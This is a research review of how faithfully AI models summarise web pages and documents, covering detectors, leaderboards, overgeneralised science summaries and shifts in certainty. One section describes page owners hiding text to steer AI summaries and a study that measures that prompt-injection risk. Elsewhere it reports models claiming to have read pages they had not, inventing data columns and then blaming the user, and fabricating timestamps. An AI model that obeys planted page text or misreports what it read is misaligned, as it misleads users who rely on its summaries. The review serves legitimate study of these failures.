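In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants say so when they cannot open a page. On 31 October 2026 they gave the consumer versions of GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 the addresses of a Facebook post and a WeChat article and asked about the contents. In five of the six answers, the assistant said it could not open the page. In the sixth, Gemini 3 described a suspended rubbish collection but cited no source and did not show that the information came from the Facebook post.

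The same three assistants were also asked about a factory's groundwater permit. Without a web address, GPT-6 and Claude said they could not find the figures, and Gemini gave wrong ones. When given the address of an openly accessible investigation that contained the figures, all three answered correctly. These single cases cannot establish a failure rate, but they suggest that current assistants usually say so when they cannot open a page.

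Older systems often did not report that they had failed to read a source. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a model that invented columns named "Month", "Day" and "Hour" for a data file. When the resulting program failed, the model told the user to check the data. Reports of failure could also be wrong. In *Web Intellectual Property at Risk* (2025), Gemini replied that it could not access web pages when asked to "retrieve" information from an address, but it described a site's contents when the request began "tell me about".

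The wording of a request may still matter. In one of their tests on public pages, Chen and colleagues told the models to say plainly if they could not read a page, and between 13% (OpenAI) and 46% (xAI) of the answers did so. In another test, they asked for a current value from a public data feed and demanded only the value, which left the models no room to admit a failure. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite failed to fetch an earthquake feed in every round and made up timestamps that matched the time of the question except for the year. The two tests differed in other ways too, so they don't prove that the instructions made the difference.

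A link beside the answer doesn't prove that the system read the page. The xAI tool cited the page in nearly every answer, including those that described it as unreadable. Agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps, can also skip the page and answer from the short extracts in a list of search results. *PreFlect* (2026) lists this among agents' recurring failures, and *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) found that an agent repeated false statements from these extracts.

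Researchers who check AI answers against the cited pages run into the same barriers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) used a browser to open 600 cited addresses that a link checker could not classify. Of these, 11% were dead and 57% led to a paywall, a bot check or a similar block. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical answers in AI Overviews, left out the 11.7% of cited pages that its software could not read. Xu and colleagues, who also audited AI Overviews, could compare claims only with the text their crawler retrieved, which may be less than Google had.

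Zhang studied a collection of claims, each with a cited page that supported it in 2023. When Zhang counted every HTTP 200 response as the real page, 21.9% of the pages no longer seemed to support their claims. The figure fell to 5.8% after Zhang excluded responses without usable content. An audit that doesn't exclude them can therefore report several times too many unsupported claims.

### Text that people do not see

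Some page owners add text to steer what an AI system writes about the page, and visitors may be unable to see it. Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on the form in which the system receives the page. The full HTML contains it, extracted text may contain it, and a screenshot normally does not. Harmless hidden text can also mislead a program. Xu and colleagues had to discard the results of seven searches because the crawler they used picked up a message, which Google did not display to users, that no AI Overview was available.

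In tests, models have sometimes followed instructions planted in a page. Developers now train them to treat a page's words as material to summarise, not as instructions, which reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee safety. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) sets out a way to measure the remaining risk. The study had two models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B IT, summarise pages with and without planted text, once from the full code and once from the visible text. Comparing the two summaries of a page isolates the effect of its hidden text.

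A summary that repeats hidden text is faithful to the text the model received but not to the page a visitor sees. An automatic judge that checks the summary against the same extracted text would pass it. Limiting the input to visible text removes this problem, but a summary could still repeat false statements in the visible text.

### Receiving a page and summarising it

Chen and colleagues chose codes that a simple text match could find, so their results would not depend on how well a model understood the page. Foley's score counts words regardless of their order, and each SimpleQA question has a single fact as its answer. A system could therefore pass all these tests and still write bad summaries, for instance by leaving out a warning it could have quoted on request.

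## Laboratory tests for fabricated and contradicted claims

In a laboratory test, the model receives the text directly, and the difficulty is finding the unsupported claims among thousands of summaries. Having people check every summary is slow and expensive, so most published hallucination rates come from checking programs, which also make mistakes.

### How a program scores a summary

ROUGE, the traditional score for summaries, is based on the words a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts matching words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps between them. Suppose the reference for the fictional Pellworth page is "walkers gained 24 minutes of sleep". The summary "walkers lost 24 minutes of sleep" matches five of the six words and three of the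 five pairs, although it reports the opposite result. The correct summary "People who walked slept 24 minutes longer" matches only two words and one pair.

ROUGE doesn't compare a summary with its source, so it can give two models the same score when one is more faithful. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) both scored 0.47 on ROUGE-1, but their faithfulness scores were 0.91 and 0.95.

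An entailment detector compares the summary with the source. It is usually a small language model that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To score a summary, a program uses the source as the premise and each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis. It then averages the probabilities of implication, or counts the sentences for which that probability exceeds 0.5. A contradicted claim should get a high probability of contradiction, and a fabricated one should usually get a high probability of "neither".

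Detectors do not always agree with annotators. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used a small detector to score clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An annotator also graded 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average grade for unsupported claims was 1.55, the lowest of the six. These grades had almost no correlation with the detector's average score (−0.06, where 0 means no relation).

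Williams explains that an invented claim can receive a normal score because it is medically plausible and conflicts with nothing in the trial record. Such a claim should still fail, because entailment requires the record to support it, so the detector seems to have responded to plausibility as well as support. Its average scores, from 0.16 to 0.25 depending on the model, are also too low to take literally, since they would mean that the record supported only a small minority of the sentences. This evidence is tentative because it comes from one annotator and 51 summaries, but it is a reason to distrust small entailment detectors on long, technical records.

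A detector may be more accurate if a model first splits the summary into individual claims for it to check separately. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested this on four collections of summaries that people had already labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries that a detector flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. On the hardest collection, splitting raised the score of a small detector called HHEM-2.1-Open from 53% to 67%. GPT-4o did slightly worse with lists of claims, averaging 73% across the four collections, compared with 77% when it read whole summaries under a different prompt. Splitting may not help a large model, and a claim can lose its context when it is separated from its sentence.

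GPT-4o was the automatic judge here, and newer judges are better. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several judges on 12 sets of claims, scoring each out of 100. GPT-4o averaged 76 and GPT-4.1 averaged 83. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 77 when answering directly and 84 when reasoning step by step first. The researchers also trained a detector with only 8 billion parameters that scored higher than GPT-5.2, so a good judge needs suitable training but need not be a large model.

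### How well the scores agree with people

Researchers test hallucination detectors by comparing their results with human annotations. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, mark the faulty passages in summaries by ten models. A passage was labelled "unwanted" if it contradicted the source or was both unsupported and untrue, "benign" if it was absent from the source but true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept, and "questionable" if people might disagree about it. Each summary received the label of its worst passage.

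Even specialists found this difficult. When they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement reached 0.75 on the clear cases, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate class.

The detectors did far worse than the people. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 58%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. But low scores were almost inevitable, because the researchers had picked articles whose summaries five popular detectors disagreed about. The same kind of detector does much better on more ordinary summaries. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 63% on FaithBench and, with the same prompt, 85% on RAGTruth, another collection of summaries.

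They then built a judge called FaithJudge. Before judging a summary, it reads other summaries of the same article, along with the errors that human annotators marked in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 FaithBench summaries with unwanted errors (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 clean ones (87%), for a balanced accuracy of 84%. The best detector without such examples reached 69%. FaithJudge also flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition, so its results depend partly on whether benign additions count as errors.

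FaithJudge works only for articles that people have already annotated. That suits a leaderboard, where every model summarises the same texts, but FaithJudge cannot check a summary of a new web page.

The human labels can be wrong too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for unsupported claims in two older collections of news summaries. Two people then reviewed cases in which at least one model disagreed with the original label. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one collection and 55 of 63 from the other. Measured against the corrected labels, the models' accuracy at detecting unsupported claims was 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points higher.

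Some of this gain comes from the method, because the reviewers checked only labels that at least one model disagreed with. If both models disagreed with a label, changing it could only help them. If only one disagreed, changing the label left their average accuracy the same, since exactly one model was right either way. The review therefore could not lower the average. The reviewers were also two of the study's authors, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding.

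The individual cases are better evidence. Both models reported errors in 44 summaries that the original annotators had passed, and the reviewers agreed with the models on 43. Of 40 summaries that the annotators had marked as faulty but both models had passed, the reviewers cleared 27. A model that disagrees with an old benchmark may therefore be right.

### Errors per claim and per summary

Even with a perfect detector, the error rate depends on whether researchers count claims or summaries. If each summary contains 13 independent atomic claims, and each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 75% of summaries (1 − 0.9¹³) will contain at least one error. A researcher could therefore truthfully report an error rate of either 10% or 75%.

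In general, if each of *n* claims has a chance *p* of being wrong, the share of summaries with an error is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Counting errors per sentence gives a much lower rate than counting the summaries that contain an error, even when the work is equally good, which helps to explain why some figures seem far apart. Williams cites a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from medical summaries and found a hallucination in 1.47% of them. The clinicians classed 44% of these errors as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If every summary had ten sentences, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put an error in about 14% of summaries.

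Real errors are not independent. If a model confuses the two groups in the Pellworth study, it may get several claims in the same summary wrong, so the errors fall in fewer summaries than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, some summaries would be wrong throughout and the rest entirely right, and a 10% error rate per claim would also be a 10% rate per summary. In practice, the share of 13-claim summaries with at least one error would probably lie between 10% and 75%, and finding where requires a test that reports error rates both per claim and per summary.

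### Vectara's leaderboard

Many of the hallucination rates that people quote for summaries come from a leaderboard that Vectara has published since 2023. Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI tools to businesses, including HHEM, the detector that scores the leaderboard.

In the test, a model receives a text and a prompt to summarise it using only the information given, without inference or outside knowledge. The summary may be at most a fifth as long as the original. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so one small unsupported inference counts as much as a wholly invented story. The rate excludes texts that a model declines to summarise, which could make a model that refuses the hard ones look more reliable than it is. Vectara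 therefore also publishes the share of texts each model summarises, and its list of the best 25 models at the launch of the new test excluded those that summarised fewer than 95%.

The original test used about 1,000 texts. Tamber and colleagues report that the median text had about 217 words and that a quarter had 42 or fewer, which is shorter than many web page paragraphs. By August 2025, the leading models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.3%. On 1,000 texts, the best of these models would produce only about seven fewer faulty summaries than the worst, which is too small a difference to rank them with confidence.

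In late 2025, Vectara replaced these texts with a private collection of more than 7,700. The new texts are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, such as a technical manual on how a chip's pins control the way a device starts up.

Rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. The earlier rates of about 1% were therefore no guide to long or technical documents. The rise doesn't show that models had become worse at summarising, because the texts were longer and harder and the wording of the prompt had also changed. Developers have since released successors to all the leading models in this comparison, so the figures describe only late 2025.

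If each summary makes 13 claims, and errors are again assumed to be independent, a rate of 3.3% per summary corresponds to about one wrong claim in 390, and 13.6% to about one in 90. So a system with the higher rate could still get nearly every claim right.

### Do reasoning models summarise worse?

Several of the models with high rates are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The same pattern had appeared on the old texts. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reports a rate of 14.3% for the reasoning model R1 and 3.9% for DeepSeek's earlier model V3. The difference could come from reasoning itself, but it could also come from the length of the summaries, the detector's errors or the rules in the prompt.

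If length alone caused the difference, with R1 and V3 equally likely to get any single claim wrong, R1's summaries would need about 3.9 times as many claims as V3's. Gemini 3 Pro's would need about 4.4 times as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. Differences that large are unlikely when the models summarise the same texts under the same length limit, so length may explain part of the gap but probably not most of it.

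The effect of detector error is harder to rule out. If *r* is the true share of faulty summaries, *d* the share of these that the detector catches, and *f* the share of sound summaries that it wrongly flags, then

published rate = *r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*.

When a model makes few real errors, wrongly flagged summaries can account for most of its published error rate. If a detector wrongly flagged 13% of sound summaries, as FaithJudge did on its hard cases, a model that never made a mistake would still have a published error rate of 13%.

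HHEM must do better than that on at least some summaries, because it flagged only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. Even if all of those flags were false alarms, HHEM wrongly flagged only about 3% of that model's sound summaries. False alarms alone could explain Gemini 3 Pro's rate only if HHEM flagged that model's sound summaries about four times as often. This could happen if Gemini 3 Pro rephrases its sources more freely, since close copies may be easier for a small detector to confirm. People would need to check a random sample of summaries from both models to find out.

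The prompt is another possible explanation. It forbids inference and outside knowledge, so a model breaks the rules even if it correctly states a consequence the text only implies or correctly adds a missing year. In FaithBench, 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had a benign addition as their worst fault. The model ranked fourth of ten when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted errors, but joint seventh when they also counted questionable and benign passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, but a reasoning model that works out implications before writing may be even more inclined to include them.

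Results from a different judge also count against a general rule that reasoning in itself makes models less faithful. On the FaithJudge leaderboard in 2025, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) had hallucination rates of 6.7% and 9.8%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which do not write out reasoning steps, had rates of 15.9% and 16.4%. These rates are not directly comparable with Vectara's, because the two leaderboards use different texts and FaithJudge also covers tasks such as answering questions.

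The evidence therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that some reasoning models in 2025 wrote summaries that failed Vectara's strict test unusually often. Reasoning does help with the related task of finding unsupported claims, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77 without it and 84 with it. A fair experiment would have one model summarise the same texts with reasoning on and off, keep the summaries the same length, and have people sort the errors into unwanted and benign.

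### Long texts and several texts at once

When Vectara divided its new collection of texts into ten groups by length, hallucination rates generally rose with length. They were also consistently higher for complex texts than for simple ones. The test's design may explain part of the rise with length, even if models also lose track of long documents. A summary may be up to a fifth as long as its source, so longer texts allow longer summaries, which have more room for errors.

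If a model gets 0.5% of claims wrong whatever the length of the source, a summary with four claims has about a 2% chance of containing an error, while one with 40 claims has about an 18% chance. The error rate per summary would rise ninefold even though the model was equally accurate on both texts. A rate per claim would separate the effect of summary length from changes in the model's accuracy.

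Evidence from human annotators is scarce for long texts because annotation becomes harder and more expensive as texts grow. Half of the FaithBench passages had between 106 and 380 words. The Pellworth page would fit in that range, but a long magazine article would not. Even Vectara's longest texts, at 32,000 tokens, are about a quarter of the length Anthropic estimates for a typical research paper.

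When a summary covers several documents, the scorer also has to decide what counts as support. Suppose a model receives the corrected Pellworth page, which gives 24 minutes, and a news report from the summer that repeats the old figure of 31. Both figures pass if a claim needs support from only one document, but both fail if no document may contradict it. A stricter and more useful rule would require the summary to give each figure with its source, and preferably to add that the clinic later corrected the higher one. Because the choice of rule can change whether a summary counts as faithful, a hallucination rate for answers drawn from several pages means little unless the rule is stated.

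Vectara's test and FaithBench avoid this problem by giving the model only one text. Williams came closer to a search assistant's situation by supplying ten research abstracts along with each clinical trial's record. But the prompt told the models to treat the abstracts only as background, and the scoring compared the summary only with the trial record. The experiment therefore tests whether extra reading makes a summary of one document more faithful, not how well models combine sources.

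### Trials of remedies

Giving the models the abstracts as well helped very little. Williams had the three models summarise 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers, which gave 1,800 summaries without the abstracts and 1,800 with them. With the abstracts, the average probability that the record implied a sentence rose by 0.0125, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of sentences above the 0.5 threshold rose by 1.3 percentage points. If each summary had ten sentences, that would be about one more sentence above the threshold in every eight summaries. With so many pairs to compare, even this small change is very unlikely to be due to chance.

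The gain may also have nothing to do with fabrication, because the detector's scores were unrelated to the annotator's grades for unsupported claims. The abstracts might even have introduced new unsupported claims, since a model given ten papers about a drug could add true details that are not in the trial record. To measure this effect, people would have to grade both sets of summaries.

Another approach is to train the model to prefer faithful summaries. Lakara and colleagues took good summaries and made a spoiled copy of each. A program found the names and figures, a language model replaced them with false ones, and some sentences were then rewritten to include unsupported material. Training used pairs made up of a good summary and its spoiled copy, with the loss

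*L* = −log σ(β(*g* − *s*)).

Here *g* is the logarithm of how many times more probable the good summary has become since training began, and *s* is the same for the spoiled one. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much weight the difference between *g* and *s* gets. The loss falls as the good summary gains probability relative to the spoiled one. This trains the model directly against wrong details, which ordinary training on good examples does not do.

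The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, before any extra training and after this kind.

| Model size (parameters) | ROUGE-1 before | ROUGE-1 after | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

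The gains in faithfulness shrink as the models grow, partly because the larger ones had less room to improve. The shortfall from a perfect score fell by roughly a fifth to a quarter at every size, although rounding makes the figure for the largest model uncertain. Ordinary training on good summaries gave the two larger models the same faithfulness scores, so the spoiled copies helped only the two smaller ones. All four models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the trend gives little reason to expect a large effect in those.

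How the researchers spoiled the summaries also mattered. The smallest model scored 0.77 for faithfulness with light rewriting. With heavy rewriting it scored 0.71, slightly below its score before training. Lakara and colleagues suggest that if the bad version differs too much in style, the model learns to recognise the style rather than the factual errors.

Developers can also change how the software picks each word without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus to the score of every word that appears in the source before the software converts the scores into probabilities. A bonus of δ multiplies a word's odds against any word without the bonus by e^δ, which is about 2.7 for a bonus of 1. In one version, the bonus grows when the source strongly changes the model's predictions.

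The benefit depended on the task. When Llama 3 8B wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, this version scored 66.9 on an automatic measure of factual consistency, while an earlier method of the same general kind, context-aware decoding, scored 45.8. Their ROUGE-L scores were nearly the same, at 12.6 and 12.9. On longer summaries of news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, this version scored 97.2 for factual consistency, but the earlier method already scored 94.6, which left little room for improvement. Both comparisons are with another decoding method, so they don't show how much a developer would gain over an unaltered model.

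The method favours individual words, but a summary is faithful only if its claims match the page. The Pellworth page contains both 56 and 64, so the simplest version gives both the same bonus, and the method does nothing to stop the model from swapping them. It also did badly on questions whose supplied text contradicted the model's stored knowledge. Mistral 7B answered 36% of those correctly with the bonus and 74% with a rival method. A summariser needs the most help when the text contradicts what the model has learned, as when a clinic has corrected a figure that many older pages repeat.

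A system can look for errors after the model has written a draft. One way is to ask the model for several answers and treat disagreement among them as a warning, on the theory that guesses will vary from one answer to the next. Pawar and colleagues tried this on their fictional financial texts with ten answers per request. In 99% of the cases with hallucinations, the program grouped all ten answers as having the same meaning, so it found no disagreement. With GPT-5.4, the basic method distinguished faulty summaries from sound ones no better than chance.

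Part of the problem was the grouping, because ten summaries of one text will resemble each other closely even if a few names or figures differ. When the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing groups with a graded measure of similarity, the chance that a faulty summary got a higher warning score than a sound one rose from 49% to 75%. This is a clear improvement but still a weak filter. The method is intended mainly for situations with no trusted text to check against, whereas a system that has just summarised a page can check the summary against that page.

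A summarising tool can therefore pass the page and its draft summary to an automatic judge. The accuracy of FaithJudge gives an idea of what such a check could achieve. On Vectara's test, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was equivalent to 136 faulty summaries in 1,000. A judge that catches 81% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 13% of sound ones would catch 111 of those 136. It would also flag about 115 of the 864 sound summaries, so about half of its warnings would be false alarms. About 3% of the summaries it passed would contain errors, compared with 13.6% without the check.

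This estimate could be too optimistic for a live page, because FaithJudge had human annotations of other summaries of the same article. It could also be too pessimistic, because FaithJudge's accuracy was measured on unusually difficult cases and judges have improved since. The calculation also ignores what happens to the flagged summaries. If the system has a model rewrite them until they pass, the easiest fix is to delete whatever the judge flagged. That would lower the hallucination rate even if the deleted sentence contained the main finding along with one wrong detail.

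## Laboratory tests for omitted qualifications and overstated findings

A checker that never misjudged whether a source supports a claim would still pass some misleading summaries. Whether it caught one would depend on how the summary lost the source's qualification.

A perfect checker would flag a summary that drops a "may", because the claim is then stronger than the one in the source. But it would pass a summary that leaves out a separate sentence, such as the warning on the fictional Pellworth page that participants chose their own group, because the source still supports every remaining claim.

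Real checkers also often miss the stronger claims, because nearly every word matches the source. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness in programs that rate how certain a text sounds. These programs score one text at a time, and confident scientific prose already scores near the top of the scale. One program gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence saying findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 to a version saying they "strongly support" it. On another program's scale of −1 to 1, scores fell by a median of 1.03 when a model had reworded findings to sound less certain, but rose by only 0.04 when it had made them sound more certain. Comparing the summary and the source side by side avoids this problem.

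### Broader conclusions in science summaries

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) made that comparison for 4,900 summaries by ten models. They began with four models from 2023 and early 2024 and added six newer ones in March 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles.

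Two coders looked for three kinds of generalisation in each text. A generic conclusion describes a whole category without any quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense conclusion describes a study's past results as if they hold now. An action-guiding conclusion recommends an action, as when a model turned results "supporting the use" of a Mediterranean diet into advice that patients should consider it. A text counted as generalised if it had at least one such conclusion, so the rates are per summary. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them, and agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

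Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, depending on what the researchers asked for.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
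| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The study's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the counts in the table minus the 20 abstracts that were already general. A model could broaden only the other 80 abstracts, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of them when told to avoid inaccuracies.

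The Claude models did best. Peters and Chin-Yee report that none of them differed significantly from the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5 did, but it generalised in only one more summary than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (41 compared with 40). Both models generalised about twice as often as the abstracts.

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same developer. With the plain request, the count rose from 51 to 89 between the two LLaMA models and from 19 to 40 between Claude 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, generalising less than ChatGPT-4o.

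These results may apply mainly to medicine. The researchers tested the six newer models only on medical texts, and leading medical journals prefer to report results in the past tense. Scientists had already generalised their findings in 88 of the other 100 abstracts, so a model could broaden only the remaining 12.

For the full articles, the researchers also had expert-written digests from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The models' summaries generalised significantly more than the articles, but the digests did not. The odds of generalising more broadly than the article were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the digests (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

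Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times as likely", but an odds ratio usually exceeds the ratio of the two rates. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If, for example, 30% of the digests contained a generalised conclusion, their odds would be 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 would give the models odds of 2.08, or a rate of about 68%, which is a little over twice the rate for the digests.

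The figure of 4.85 is also an average across models with very different results. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its developer interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models.

### When a broader sentence is an error

Peters and Chin-Yee judged whether a summary went further than its source, not whether its conclusions were warranted, so their study tests faithfulness rather than factual accuracy. They accept that a generic sentence can be justified. If many good studies agree that a drug works, "the drug works" is a fair statement and is easier to read than a list of samples and doses. But they argue that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get claims with the same scope as the text's own.

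In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects to using abstracts as the standard for judging summaries. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and researchers routinely generalise further in their discussion sections. Readers also expect a summary to help them make sense of a finding. On this view, many of the supposed errors are ordinary scientific inference, which the study cannot distinguish from exaggeration.

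This objection is convincing for some of the examples. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers in adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated". That change seems unlikely to harm anyone. Another abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. Its summary left out the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and a doctor or parent could act on it. The study counts each case equally as an overgeneralised summary, so its rates cannot show how many summaries would mislead a reader.

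The digests weaken the claim that a useful summary has to generalise. Their writers also condensed articles for busy readers but largely kept to the originals' scope. However, as Grawitch notes, they wrote for clinicians, who may need less interpretation than the general public.

Another limitation of using the source as the standard is that the source may itself be overstated. *Spin* is the practice of presenting a trial's results as more favourable than they are. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) had models rate pairs of medical abstracts, one with spin and one without, and compared their ratings with experts' ratings from an earlier study. In general, spin affected the models' ratings more than the experts'. A faithful summary of a spun abstract will repeat the exaggeration, and these results give little reason to expect the model to detect it.

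### Retests on newer models

Grawitch used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's paper. The summaries did not reliably contain the same kinds of generalisation. Grawitch calls this test anecdotal. It also used only one paper, and a paper about overgeneralisation is an unusual text to summarise.

Belem and colleagues provide much more evidence on models from 2026, although they measured changes in certainty, not in scope. They used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Models paraphrased the sentences or rewrote them for another audience, such as newspaper readers. GPT-5.4-mini compared each new version with the original, with neither labelled, and judged whether one expressed the finding with more certainty. The researchers ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the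 second time, and counted a pair as unchanged if GPT-5.4-mini chose the original as more certain in one order and the new version in the other.

The table gives the results for the largest model they tested from each of three developers.

| Model | News version more certain | News version less certain | Radiology paraphrase more certain | Radiology paraphrase less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
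| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

In 2026, models still often changed how certain findings sounded, but not always in the same direction. When GPT-5.4 rewrote findings as news, it weakened them about twice as often as it strengthened them. Larger models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 altered 56% of news sentences, compared with 75% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the smallest model in its family.

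People often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, so any single judgement is doubtful. Among the 129 people who checked a sample of the pairs, agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance. GPT-5.4-mini, the judge, tracked the average human judgement better than a typical individual did. Its random mistakes could inflate the totals in the table, but would not explain why most models raised certainty much more often than they lowered it.

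The imbalance also can't be explained by hedged sentences having more room to become firmer, because it still appeared when Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of sentences with low and high certainty. Apart from GPT-5.4-nano, the five models in their main test strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings and weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain.

A rewritten sentence is easier to score than a summary of a page, because the rewrite has to include the original claim. The researchers also gave the five models whole documents, including 500 academic abstracts to summarise as if for a literature review. The judge first matched each claim in an abstract to its counterpart in the summary. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These rates are per claim, so they cannot be compared directly with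 Peters and Chin-Yee's rates per summary. The researchers have not yet validated the matching step against human judgements.

Claims may also become stronger when a model rewrites text that a model has already rewritten, such as a web page that is itself an AI-written summary. After one paraphrase by Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the radiology sentences sounded more certain than the original, and after five, 40% did. For the scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

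Models may overstate findings because they find them too credible. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, more highly than either laypeople or scientists did, and suggests that this could explain why models overuse generics in summaries. To test a similar idea, Belem and colleagues asked models how much they supported each claim, but found no meaningful correlation between the answers and the changes in certainty. This is evidence against the explanation for hedges, but the explanation could still hold for generic sentences.

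### Five levels of doubt in clinical notes

*Possible or Definite?* tests whether summaries preserve the exact degree of doubt. The researchers collected 1,200 clinical documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program found 9,184 pairs in these documents, each consisting of a word or phrase expressing doubt or denial and the condition it applied to. Each pair belongs to one of five levels: certainly absent, probably present, possibly present, undetermined, or only something to check for.

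About a third of the pairs in the study's results, 3,233, are plain negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia" rather than hedges. The other 5,951 express doubt. Two of the authors checked 891 pairs and found that the program had extracted about 82% of them correctly.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, summarised the documents for a clinician taking over a patient's care. For example, in the sentence "Opacity at the left lung base, possible pneumonia," the condition is pneumonia, and "possible" puts it at the third level. The table shows how the benchmark would classify five versions of this sentence, and how often each outcome occurred across the three models. The "guarded" prompt, explained below, added instructions to keep to the source.

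| Wording in the summary | Outcome | Plain prompt | Guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
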